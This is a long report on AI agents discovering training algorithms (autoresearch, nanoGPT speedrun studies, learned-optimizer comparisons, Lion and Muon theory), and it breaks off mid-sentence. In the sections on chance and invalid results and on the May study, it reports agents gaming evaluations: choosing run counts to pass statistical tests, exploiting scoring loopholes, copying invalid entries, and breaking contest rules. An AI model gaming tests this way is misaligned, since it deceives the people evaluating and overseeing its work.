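Andrej Karpathy drew wide attention to this kind of search in March 2026 with a small program called autoresearch. Kahn (2026) describes how it works in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. The agent may edit only one file of about 630 lines, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. Each experiment trains a small language model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts new text. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version. About 12 experiments fit into an hour. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* explains that the file's version history also serves as a memory, because the agent reads it before planning the next experiment.

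Karpathy tried this on nanochat, his own code for training small language models, which he had already tuned by hand. In two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and kept about 20 changes. It found them on a 12-layer model, but according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), their benefits added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. The larger model's "time to GPT-2" fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines this measure as the time eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. The result on the larger model is stronger evidence than the 20 separate successes. One five-minute run can look good by luck, but 20 lucky changes would be unlikely to cut training time by 11% on a different model.

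The agent could redesign the optimizer or the model, but a gain of this size may not require that. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave the autoresearch task to conventional tuning software that could change only 14 settings, such as the learning rates, the batch size and the number of layers. Every method started from a score of about 0.991 bits per byte (lower is better) and had 24 hours of training time. The researchers ran each method three times.

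| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| TPE, a standard tuner that models which settings have worked | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole file | 0.9770 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model | The whole file | 0.9814 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Conventional tuner that let Opus 4.6 override 30% of its proposals | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

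TPE and the Opus agent effectively tied, since the difference between them is far smaller than the variation between repeated searches. Access to the whole file let the agent make design changes, but its results were no better than good settings alone could achieve. Kahn reports that Karpathy had dismissed older automated design methods as far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments. On this task, at least, those abilities helped little by themselves, though the best result came from combining a language model with a conventional tuner.

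### The nanoGPT optimizer speedrun

Keller Jordan's nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a more demanding test. Contestants train a GPT model with 124 million parameters to a set loss. The main track scores them on time, so faster code counts as much as a better learning rule. The optimizer track fixes the data and architecture, and contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial weights and some hyperparameters. Their score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28 on new text.

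Because this track counts steps, a faster implementation doesn't improve the result. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which also tested agents on this track, points out that an optimizer can win even if each of its steps is slow. A record therefore doesn't necessarily mean faster training.

Tuning still matters a good deal. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, Muon needs 3,500 steps with its reference settings and 3,325 with the official tuned settings. Tests of agents therefore often start from tuned settings, which leave fewer easy gains.

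### May 2026: two agents and the human records

For *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) work on the optimizer track for two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. That averages 84 GPU-minutes per run, roughly four times as long as the Lion search spent on each candidate.

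The agents could read the contest's past records and the public proposals for new ones. Prime Intellect stopped and restarted them several times with different instructions:

| Stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Separate searches | 3,100 steps | 3,296 steps |
| Only ideas that passed a novelty check | No improvement | No improvement |
| Continuation with all earlier results | 3,040 | 3,037 |
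| Restart from the latest human records | 2,930 | 2,950 |

When the study began, the best public record was 3,225 steps, which Claude Code beat in its first search. People then lowered the record to 2,990 steps, fewer than either agent had needed. Bakouch (2026), who worked on the study, recalled in the talk *the era of (auto) research* that the team then restarted the agents from the human records of the previous few weeks. Claude Code's final recipe needed 60 fewer steps than the best human one, an improvement of 2%.

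Most of that recipe came from other people's public work. Its core was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contestant had proposed. The recipe also used SOAP for some of the weight matrices, set a minimum size for each update relative to the weights, and damped changes in the overall size of the weights. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because it had stopped working and looked through the new proposals when the team restarted it. Neither agent reliably checked for new proposals while running.

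The recipe includes SOAP, which the agents had dropped during the first stage. Prime Intellect thinks they may have dropped it too early. The agents often tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the ordinary learning rate, which put it at a disadvantage against a tuned Muon. They also tended to add components without testing whether the old ones were still useful. When Claude Code finally made a thorough attempt to remove parts and retune the rest, it saved about 20 steps.

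The team intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the contest's rules or spent too long on one method. Early on, the team repeated the written instruction to keep improving after beating 3,500 steps. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions and was idle for about 22 hours of its first search. Codex hardly ever stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

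### August 2026: eighteen models without the internet

The second study removed access to those records. Prime Intellect tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight H200 GPUs with no internet connection. The agents started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps. They knew a better one existed but not what was in it. By then a contestant had submitted a recipe that needed 2,600 steps, though the organisers had not yet accepted it.

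Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best result for every model. Some of them were:

| Model | Best after 24 hours | Final best | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 steps | 2,726 steps | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
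| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human one. It also beat May's result of 2,930 steps, even though that result built directly on human records. About half of Fable 5's improvement came after the first day, so a short test would have missed much of it.

GPT-5.5, which appeared in both studies, reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could draw on human records. In August it saved only 56 steps from the starting recipe, partly because the run was much shorter. But even in May, it had reached only 3,296 steps before it received Claude Code's notes. GPT-5.5 seems to have gained more from others' ideas than from its own search.

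Almost all the models found similar ideas: better rescaling of gradients, limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. The results depended more on how carefully the models experimented than on which ideas they found. Weaker models often rejected a whole family of methods after one bad run, or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful normalization method this way.

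Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 beat its own best result by retuning a setting it had already explored, and Kimi K3 deleted two components that a newer one had made useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, which are hard to find by random mutation.

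The models also tested theories on small problems before trying them in a training run. Muon repeatedly applies a polynomial, ax + bx³ + cx⁵, to bring the strength of every direction in an update close to 1. Kimi K3 calculated that the usual coefficients leave strengths between 0.68 and 1.13, and it found others that bring them all within 0.001 of 1. This should have been an improvement, since the step is meant to bring strengths close to 1, but in training the loss rose from 3.287 to 3.289. GPT-5.6 Sol also found that a mathematically cleaner version of this step made training slightly worse. Both agents kept the version that trained better, but neither result explains why a less exact calculation would be better.

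Much of this behaviour came from the models themselves. *Prime Agent* (2026) compared Prime Intellect's own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, with alternatives for three models. The choice of harness had little effect on the records compared with the noise, but models ran more side experiments when the harness gave them a persistent programming session.

No run in August produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect suggests that the contest may be partly responsible, since frequent scores reward small improvements, but it could not rule out a real limit in the models. When it let a few agents search for research papers, they became slightly less creative. Prime Intellect is also not strongly convinced that recipes from such a contest would work for training large models.

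### Chance and invalid results

The final loss varies between runs of the same recipe because of random initial weights and other noise. An agent that tries thousands of recipes will therefore find some that look better by luck. In August, a record counted only if the average loss over eight runs was below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average loss was exactly 3.28 would pass about one time in a thousand.

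That implies that single runs typically vary by about 0.0013. If an agent ran a useless change 1,000 times, the luckiest run would probably beat the average by about 0.004, nearly three times the margin that an eight-run average must clear. Averaging makes luck much less of a problem, but an agent that submitted 100 recipes with a true loss of 3.28 would still have roughly a one-in-ten chance of passing at least once.

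The agents faced the same noise during their searches. Prime Intellect deliberately didn't tell them that two runs with the same random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and other random choices) can still differ slightly, because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. The agents discovered this themselves in 42 runs. Since this variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, they could detect smaller improvements by comparing recipes on one seed.

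The ranking of models is less certain than the individual records. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model with the same harness differed by about 54 steps, more than the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. Fable 5's run then lasted three times as long as Opus 5's, so its large final lead comes from the extra time as well as any difference in ability.

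Some agents in earlier experiments exploited the rules, for example by choosing the number of runs to get past the statistical test. The August study prevented this by using a fixed set of eight runs. A monitoring model also wrote hundreds of hourly reports on the study and found no cheating.

Open contests are harder to police. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which more than 1,000 people, most of them using coding agents, submitted over 2,000 small language models and their training code. Many entries made only minor changes to the leading ones. When an invalid entry got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied its method and kept developing it. OpenAI had to build an agent to flag suspicious entries for human review.

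*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern across a wider range of AI research tasks. It examined 252 solutions, each the best of an agent's three attempts at a task. After human review, only three counted as novel, and these used familiar components in an unexpected way. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to find a valid new approach.

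### How often agents change the way a model learns

The speedrun covers only one kind of training, with a strong optimizer already in place. *AI4AI-Bench*, by Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), tested agents on ten research projects. Eight use very different training algorithms, including preference training, reinforcement learning, image generation and ways of making a model forget. The other two combine or shrink existing models without training. An agent had four hours and one GPU to improve each project's algorithm, and could check its progress with a quick proxy test. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator the agent could not use.

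A score of 0.1 meant the new code did as well as the original, and 1.0 meant a perfect result. Six systems, tested at different levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts and averaged 0.166. In 124 attempts, the agent scored below 0.1 because it made the algorithm worse or produced no usable model.

These averages look lower than they should because a perfect result is often impossible. For a language model, a perfect result would mean predicting every word of new text with complete certainty. The scale also has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how much a good researcher could have achieved in the same four hours.

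Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the changes in the submissions into two groups. Changes to the run affect settings such as the training time, the hyperparameters and the choice of saved model. Changes to learning affect the loss, the source of feedback, the update rule or the training data. Of the 263 submissions that could be classified, 141 changed only the run and scored 0.126 on average. The other 122 changed learning, usually along with the run, and averaged 0.226.

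More reasoning effort made agents much more likely to change how the model learned. The share that did so rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Stronger systems also made such changes more often, so the better scores may be partly due to the stronger systems rather than the changes.

One task accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128. The task's original code trained a language model to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning, and the model solved 17% of them. Five submissions reached 100% by generating many puzzles, calculating the best move at every step and training the model to imitate those moves. Finding a better method for a problem is a valuable research skill, but the agents did not invent this one, since imitation is a much older idea than the algorithm it replaced.

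*NanoGPT-Bench*, from the company Intology, also found that agents used most of their computation to tune hyperparameters. Claude Code and autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often than Codex did, but tended to avoid implementing them. The agents recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made on the benchmark's speedrun tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 82%, since Intology's agents had under three days to match five months of human progress.

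### Where the human records came from

People also rely heavily on known methods. In April 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, classified all 77 records set on the main speedrun track between May 2024 and March 2026. These records together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

| Source of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | A faster library for attention | 6.7 times |
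| Adapted from earlier work with significant changes | Skip connections from an image network | 3.0 times |
| Invented for the speedrun | Muon | 1.6 times |

The factors multiply to about 31. Without the invented ideas, contestants would still have achieved a speedup of about 19 times. On a logarithmic scale, which gives equal credit for equal percentage gains, imported ideas contributed more than half of the speedup and invented ones about a seventh. The classification depends on one researcher's judgement, with help from Claude Code, and covers architecture and software as well as optimizers.

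Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four used imported or adapted ideas, none of which METR considered deep. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. METR found these contributions broadly similar to a random selection of recent human ones, though four records are too few to establish a difference.

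This gives some support to two views of the agents. One is that they mainly recombine known parts, as the failed novelty search in May and the lack of new methods in August suggest. The other is that recombination is normal research, since it also produced most of the human speedup. Both can be true, but they lead to different expectations about what happens when known ideas run low. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 human records, but a third of the later records were inventions, because contestants had already used many of the obvious methods from elsewhere.

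An agent that only recombines existing ideas would struggle more and more at that stage unless people kept publishing new ones. In May, both agents fell behind until they received the latest human records. Fable 5's result in August weakens this argument, because the model got most of the way to the human recipe using only its training and its own experiments. But its training data may have included some of the relevant ideas.

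The rates of invention are also hard to compare because METR counted any idea that originated in the speedrun as invented, while Prime Intellect looked for fundamentally new methods. Few of the human records would meet that much higher standard. Muon does, and the agents in both of Prime Intellect's studies started from Muon.

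## What happened when the methods were compared directly?

Most of the studies described so far compare a discovered algorithm with ones that people designed, such as Adam or Muon. They show whether a search worked, but not whether a different search would have done better on the same problem. In their 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues took several components of reinforcement-learning algorithms and tried to discover each one in up to five ways:

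- Black-box learning stores the component in a neural network and improves its weights, using evolution strategies in most cases and meta-gradients in one.
- Same-size distillation trains a second network to imitate the first. It uses made-up inputs, so it needs no further reinforcement learning except for occasional checks.
- Smaller distillation does the same with a network whose layers are half as wide.
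- Symbolic distillation uses mutation and selection to find a formula that imitates the network. It scores each formula on how closely it matches the network's outputs, which takes far less time than training an agent.
- Language-model proposal gives OpenAI's o3-mini a hand-designed formula and its score, asks for a better one, and repeats, as in the search that found DiscoPOP.

If a network has overfit its training tasks, another network or a formula that copies it imperfectly may not reproduce all of the overfitting. Distillation might therefore improve transfer to new tasks as well as readability.

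The components were a part of the loss called LPO, a simple optimizer, a complicated optimizer called OPEN, and the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). For all but LPG and one version of OPEN, the searches used either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or four miniature Atari games (MinAtar). The researchers then tested the finished rules on these five environments plus three other simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game. They trained agents with each rule using 16 random seeds per environment, but ran each search only once.

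### A learned limit on policy changes

LPO replaces part of PPO, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Let r be the action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A, the advantage, measure how much better than expected the action was. PPO tries to increase r × A minus a penalty:

penalty = max(0, (r − clipped r) × A)

PPO clips r to between 0.8 and 1.2. If A is 1 and r reaches 1.5, the penalty is 0.3, which cancels the gain from raising r above 1.2. Moving the policy further on the same batch therefore gains nothing. LPO learns a different penalty. This test was the fairest because the network and the language model both started from PPO's penalty.

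The black-box network and its distilled copies performed about equally well, and the copies often transferred slightly better. The language model's formulas were clearly the worst on the training tasks and the best on new ones. Goldie and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the formulas are close to PPO, which works on a wide range of tasks. But a calculation with the two winning formulas shows that they behave quite differently from PPO and from each other:

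| Penalty | A good action (A = 1) becomes 1.5 times as likely | A bad action (A = −1) becomes half as likely |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Proposal found on Ant | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Proposal found on MinAtar | 0.94 | 0 |

The Ant formula slows the rise in a good action's probability but never stops it. The MinAtar formula reverses that rise if the probability gets too high, and it doesn't limit how fast a bad action's probability can fall.

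The formula may also have transferred well because the search was so short. In the conversation that the researchers reproduce, o3-mini's first reply to the Ant task caused an error. The corrected version scored 0.975, compared with 0.970 for PPO, and the next two proposals scored 0.941 and 0.630. The eventual winner was therefore the first formula that ran. With so little selection, the search had hardly any chance to fit the formula to the quirks of Ant.

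### Optimizers with few inputs and with many

The simple optimizer has eight inputs: a weight, its gradient, and six running averages of the gradient with different memory lengths. In the search on Ant, the black-box version failed to learn, and distilling it did not help. Symbolic distillation also performed poorly. Language-model proposal was by far the best method, on both the training tasks and new ones. Its Ant formula is easy to follow. It adds the gradient to a blend of two running averages, and makes the step 5% longer if the two agree in sign and 5% shorter if they don't.

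The results were very different for OPEN, which has 20 inputs. Besides gradient information, these include how far training has progressed, a weight's depth in the network, and how active the neuron it feeds is. Black-box learning worked with these inputs, and a same-size copy of the MinAtar version transferred slightly better than the original. Symbolic distillation failed badly. The formula it found on Ant amounts to a constant plus random noise, so the direction of the gradient doesn't affect the update.

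The language model failed as well. Many of its proposals crashed, even though the prompt explained every input. The code of the best one it found on Ant has two faults. It multiplies each step by 1 minus the layer's depth, and the prompt defines the last layer's depth as 1, so that layer never learns. It also divides by the neuron's activity plus 0.0000001, which can make a step ten million times larger if the neuron is inactive. The prompt may have encouraged this division, because its example reply divided the gradient by the same quantity.

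Results from a second version of OPEN, which carries a memory from step to step, suggest that the number of inputs was only part of the problem. In this version, the black-box rule was a network from an earlier project, and the language model, o3-mini, started from Adam instead of SGD. This time the model's proposal beat the black-box rule on new environments. The model had found this proposal early on, and it was very similar to Adam. Later proposals that used more of the inputs did much worse. The model had succeeded mainly by starting from a good optimizer and changing little.

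Distillation worked poorly on this version. OPEN's memory lasts throughout an agent's training, which can take tens of thousands of steps, but the copies were trained on sequences of only 20 or 100 steps.

### Learned Policy Gradient

The researchers used meta-gradients for only one component, LPG. They trained it on small grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar. Distilled copies of both sizes scored higher on average than the original, but their results varied more. For the same-size copy, the difference could be due to chance.

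The comparison included no other method. The language model had no sensible formula to start from, because nothing in the literature corresponds to LPG's list of numbers without a preassigned meaning. Symbolic distillation was impractical because LPG has a memory and takes 19 inputs at every step, so a formula that looked back over 20 steps would need 380 variables.

### How the methods rank

Goldie and colleagues also rated the methods on cost, speed and readability, judging the last of these subjectively.

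| Method | Experience needed from environments | Time to find a rule | Speed of the finished rule | Ease of reading | Ability to handle complicated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | A great deal | Long | Slow | Poor | Best |
| Same-size distillation | None beyond the original network's | Long | Slow | Poor | Good |
| Smaller distillation | None beyond the original network's | Moderate | Moderate | Poor | Good |
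| Symbolic distillation | None beyond the original network's | Moderate to long | Fast | Fair | Poor |
| Language-model proposal | Little | Short | Fast | Good | Fair |

They recommend asking a language model if the component has few, easily understood inputs and a good formula already exists. For components with many inputs, they consider black-box learning practically the only option. They suggest trying a same-size copy of most black-box rules, since it takes little extra work and sometimes helps.

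Symbolic distillation rarely improved results, which the researchers count against Chen and colleagues' suggestion that formulas should transfer better than networks. This evidence is indirect because the formulas imitated a network, so they would perform poorly if the network did. Lion instead came from a search that scored each program by training a model with it.

### Limits of the comparison

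The comparison left out direct symbolic evolution, the method behind Lion, so the results don't show how much the language model's knowledge helped compared with random mutation. A test from quantum computing shows that the answer isn't obvious. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), a conventional genetic algorithm that wrote candidates in the same form as the language model scored 47% higher than the language-model-guided search, with a fifteenth as many trials. But its higher-scoring codes were all too weak to correct an error, and the algorithm had no feedback on that weakness.

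The comparison never tested meta-gradients, the method behind DiscoRL, against the language model. Meta-gradients appeared only in the LPG test, which did not include the language model.

The optimizer comparison also gave the language-model proposals an advantage. Each proposed formula includes a learning rate, which the researchers had tuned separately for every environment, including the new ones. For SGD it ranged from 0.00025 on the pole-balancing task to 1.17 on the miniature Space Invaders. The black-box optimizers had no such setting, so they had to produce suitable step sizes in new environments without tuning. This difference may not matter to anyone who can tune a learning rate, but it means that part of the language model's apparent transfer came from tuning on the test environments. The objection applies less to LPO, because it changes only the loss and uses a conventional optimizer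 to update the weights.

Another weakness is that each search was run only once. The 16 seeds measure how reliably a finished rule trains agents, but not how reliably the method finds one. Chen and colleagues saw large differences between repeated searches for Lion, so a second run of either method could have changed some of the rankings.

Finally, o3-mini is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and the instructions it received weren't always clear. For example, the prompt for the second version of OPEN defined the running averages in a way that contradicts the Adam code below it. A failure under these conditions is weak evidence of what a stronger model with better instructions could do.

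### Evolution strategies against meta-gradients

In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024), Jackson, Lu and colleagues ran a narrower experiment that isolates the choice of outer loop. They gave LPG two additional inputs, the fraction of training completed and the total length of training. A good rule could use these to let an agent explore for longer when training is longer. They trained this extended rule both with meta-gradients, which covered only a short window of agent updates, and with evolution strategies, which scored each agent at the end of its training.

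Rewards differed greatly in size between tasks, which could have distorted the evolution strategies. The researchers therefore tested each pair of opposite changes to the rule on the same randomly chosen task and recorded only which change did better, so that tasks with large rewards had no more influence than others.

The rule found by evolution strategies adapted to the time available. In longer runs, its agents kept trying varied actions for more steps. They usually scored lower at a given step than agents on a shorter schedule, but finished with higher scores. On one grid-world task, this rule reached the top score in an eighth of the steps that ordinary LPG needed, even though both were trained with evolution strategies.

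The rule found by meta-gradients earned less reward at every training length. It changed the size of its updates during training, but followed almost the same schedule in short and long runs. This is what we would expect from short-horizon bias, because exploration lowers rewards at first and raises them only after the end of the window that meta-gradients optimize over.

Jackson and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds with a single kind of rule, so the result doesn't show that evolution strategies are always better. DiscoRL succeeded a year later with meta-gradients through short windows, using far more computing power and much more varied games. The experiment is better evidence that short windows can hide improvements that are harmful early on and beneficial only later.

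### Newer language models

The choice of language model can greatly change the outcome. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, the same search method scored 0.65 to 0.69 with GPT-5.2 and only 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude 4.5 Opus. The scores use a common scale for five environments, and each range covers two searches. Both models are newer than o3-mini, so the benefit of replacing o3-mini with a later model could depend heavily on which one is used.

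A proper rerun of the 2025 comparison would also need black-box learning on the same tasks. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that would suit such a rerun, but leaves black-box learning and symbolic search to future work. The researchers tested agents running three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS 120B, on 14 areas of machine learning. Each agent had to write components such as a loss or an optimizer, usually from an empty file, and the researchers then ran its code on datasets the agent hadn't seen.

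When one component was missing, the models produced working code in 55% to 71% of attempts. When all were missing, they did so in 18% to 41%. On the unseen datasets, the standard components had a rating of 1,144, compared with 998 for DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the three models. On the rating scale used in chess, that gap means the standard components would win about 70% of direct comparisons. DeepSeek's disadvantage was smaller on the datasets it had worked with, which suggests some overfitting. In the LPO result, by contrast, the proposals did relatively better on new tasks.

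The starting point probably explains much of the difference. In a smaller test with DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 92% when starting from standard code and 75% from empty files, and the algorithms that started from standard code performed better. Many of them stayed close to that code, as o3-mini's proposals had stayed close to Adam.

Starting points matter just as much in *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which used an unnamed language model to evolve PPO, DQN and SAC (a standard algorithm for controlling robots). The evolved programs had higher average scores than the originals in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain for SAC was 40%. But when the researchers repeated nine of the SAC searches from well-made public code, the median gain was only 2.6%. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, evolution raised the score of their own SAC from 5,094 to 9,054. The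 public version scored 11,002 before evolution and 11,065 afterwards, an improvement much smaller than the variation between runs.

Some of the larger gains come from very few successful runs. The reported improvement is 141-fold on a task in which a robot arm picks up an object and places it, but the evolved program solved the task in only one of its three test runs, scoring 2,887 in that run and less than 4 in the other two.

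Li and colleagues also compared different ways of using a fixed amount of computing, and ran each search three times. Their full method first changes one component of the algorithm at a time, then several together. It screens candidates with short training runs and gives only the best a full run. For 230 SAC candidates, this took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for training them all fully. A simpler search gave every candidate a full run, so it could test only 13. On four SAC tasks, the full method scored 0.78 on average and the simpler one 0.70. On both PPO tasks, however, the simpler search scored higher. The researchers had set the screening thresholds using SAC, so they claim an advantage for screening only on SAC. Even there, screening may not explain the difference, because the simpler search also skipped the stage of changing one component at a time.

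## Which discovered algorithms can people understand?

Goldie and colleagues rated how easy each kind of rule was to read, but reading is only part of understanding. People call an algorithm interpretable in at least three senses:

- It is readable if a person can follow its formula or code and work out a step by hand.
- It is predictable if a person can tell in advance how it will behave with new settings, models or data.
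- It is explained if people know why it trains models well.

People don't fully understand even some hand-designed algorithms. A step of Adam takes a few lines of arithmetic, but researchers later found problems on which it never converges. They have also proposed several explanations for its advantage over SGD on language models. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists uneven curvature and heavy-tailed data among them. It is therefore fairer to expect people to understand a discovered algorithm as well as they understand Adam than to expect them to understand it perfectly.

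### Lion's theory came eight months later

Lion was readable once Chen and colleagues had simplified it, and some of its behaviour, such as its need for a lower learning rate than AdamW, followed from the formula. But nobody had designed Lion to solve a particular mathematical problem or knew what it would converge to. In the slides *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer*, Liu asks, "Should we trust a randomly discovered algorithm?" Liu recalls the group at first didn't believe Lion was right and tried hard to find variants with a better theoretical basis.

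The group ended up with a theory of Lion itself. In October 2023, eight months after the Lion paper, Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues released *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*. (Lizhang Chen is not the Chen of the Lion search.) Its central result begins with a short calculation. If a is the learning rate, Lion changes each weight like this:

w ← w − a × (sign(c) + λw)

Here c blends the latest gradient with earlier ones, and λ is the strength of weight decay. The weight stops moving only where the two terms in brackets cancel:

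λw = −sign(c)

A sign is at most 1 in magnitude, so the weight must settle between −1/λ and 1/λ. It can settle anywhere in that range, because when c fluctuates around zero, its sign keeps flipping and can average to any value from −1 to 1.

Weights that start outside the range are drawn into it. A step shrinks the old weight by a factor of (1 − aλ) and then moves it by at most a, so

new |w| − 1/λ ≤ (1 − aλ) × (old |w| − 1/λ)

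The Lion search team trained one image classifier with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a λ of 10. At those settings, the limit on the size of each weight is 0.1, and any excess over it halves at least every 700 steps or so. When Lizhang Chen and colleagues trained a small image classifier with the same λ, all its weights were within the limit after about 200 steps.

Lion therefore minimizes the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. In the one-weight example, where the best weight is 3, a λ of 0.5 limits the weight to 2, so Lion stops there. A λ of 0.25 raises the limit to 4, and Lion settles around 3, as if there were no weight decay. With the same two values of λ, SGD would end at 2.4 and 2.67, because its decay always pulls the weight away from the best value.

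Raising λ should therefore speed up training without harming the result until the limit excludes the best solution. In tests on CIFAR-10, the final loss began to rise only when λ exceeded about 0.56.

It was harder to show that Lion keeps making progress once the weights are within the limit, since momentum can carry them uphill for a while. The researchers found a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling even when the loss temporarily rises, much as a rolling ball with friction loses total energy even while it climbs. If m is Lion's stored average, the quantity is

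loss + constant × sum over all weights of (|m| + λwm)

When the weights are within the limit, the added term is never negative. It is zero when the momentum is zero, or when every weight that still has momentum is already at the limit in the direction of the push. The main proof treats training as a continuous process with exact gradients. With discrete steps, the quantity falls if the learning rate is small enough.

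Lizhang Chen and colleagues found this function by working backwards from known inequalities, with some guesswork. Software can now do some of this work. *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure that turns a computer-assisted convergence proof into one based on a Lyapunov function. The procedure produced four new proofs, one of which also yielded a new optimal algorithm for a class of mathematical problems.

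We now know what problem Lion solves, but not why it beats AdamW on some image classifiers and only matches it at predicting text from a very large collection. Lion's limit on the size of the weights can't explain the difference by itself, because any optimizer with weight decay and bounded steps has such a limit. Other researchers have proved a similar result for AdamW.

### From Lion to Muon

The analysis also covers a family of optimizers called Lion-K. Lion uses the sign function, which is the slope of the absolute value, but the proof still works with the slope of another convex (bowl-shaped) function K. The choice of K determines the limit or penalty on the weights. For example, an optimizer that ignores small entries in the momentum adds a penalty that favours weights of zero, which can make a model more compact. Several older methods, including standard momentum, are special cases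 of Lion-K.

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Lizhang Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) showed that Muon belongs to the family too. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions. If K is the sum of the singular values, its slope is a matrix with the same directions but with every nonzero singular value set to 1, which is Muon's update. The earlier argument applies to singular values instead of single weights, so Muon with weight decay prevents any weight matrix from stretching an input by more than a factor of 1/λ.

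That limit is much stricter than Lion's. If every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is at Lion's limit of 1/λ, the matrix can stretch an input by 1,000/λ. Chen, Li and Liu also proved that, under certain conditions on the loss and the learning rate, Muon converges to a point where, to a first approximation, no small permitted change would lower the loss.

A theory developed for a machine-discovered optimizer thus helped explain one designed by people. But the theory assumes that Muon sets the singular values to exactly 1, while the usual code only brings them close to 1. When two of the agents in Prime Intellect's August study made this step more exact, training got slightly worse, and the theory doesn't explain why.

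A readable rule is also easy to modify. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes RLion, which replaces Lion's sign function with an arctangent because the sign function's sudden jump can prevent some models from converging. According to the Lion-K analysis, a smooth replacement also adds a penalty on weights that are already within the limit.

### What people have learned from black-box rules

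A network has no formula to edit, but researchers can study its behaviour. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* studies optimizers trained separately on four small tasks. Each optimizer was a network with a memory that took only the gradient as input. The researchers fixed the network's internal state and plotted the change it made to a weight against the gradient. For SGD, this plot is a straight line. Clipping flattens the line at both ends, momentum shifts it up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope, so the plots showed which familiar techniques a network was using.

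The networks had learned all of these behaviours, and some also lowered their learning rates on a schedule. In some cases the learned momentum exactly matched the best hand-tuned setting. The networks also had a new way of taking smaller steps after large gradients. RMSProp and Adam do this by dividing by a running average. In the networks, large gradients pushed the internal state toward the ends of an S-shaped curve, where a given gradient produced a smaller step.

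The researchers still lacked a "holistic picture" of how the mechanisms work together. The largest model that one of these optimizers trained had just 82,250 weights. The optimizer that trained it used different learning rates for different layers, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was responding to the layers themselves or to something correlated with them. VeLO would be much harder to analyse this way because it has many more inputs and uses one network to generate others.

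Symbolic distillation is a more automatic approach. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, used it on several learned optimizers. One of the resulting formulas, slightly rewritten, was

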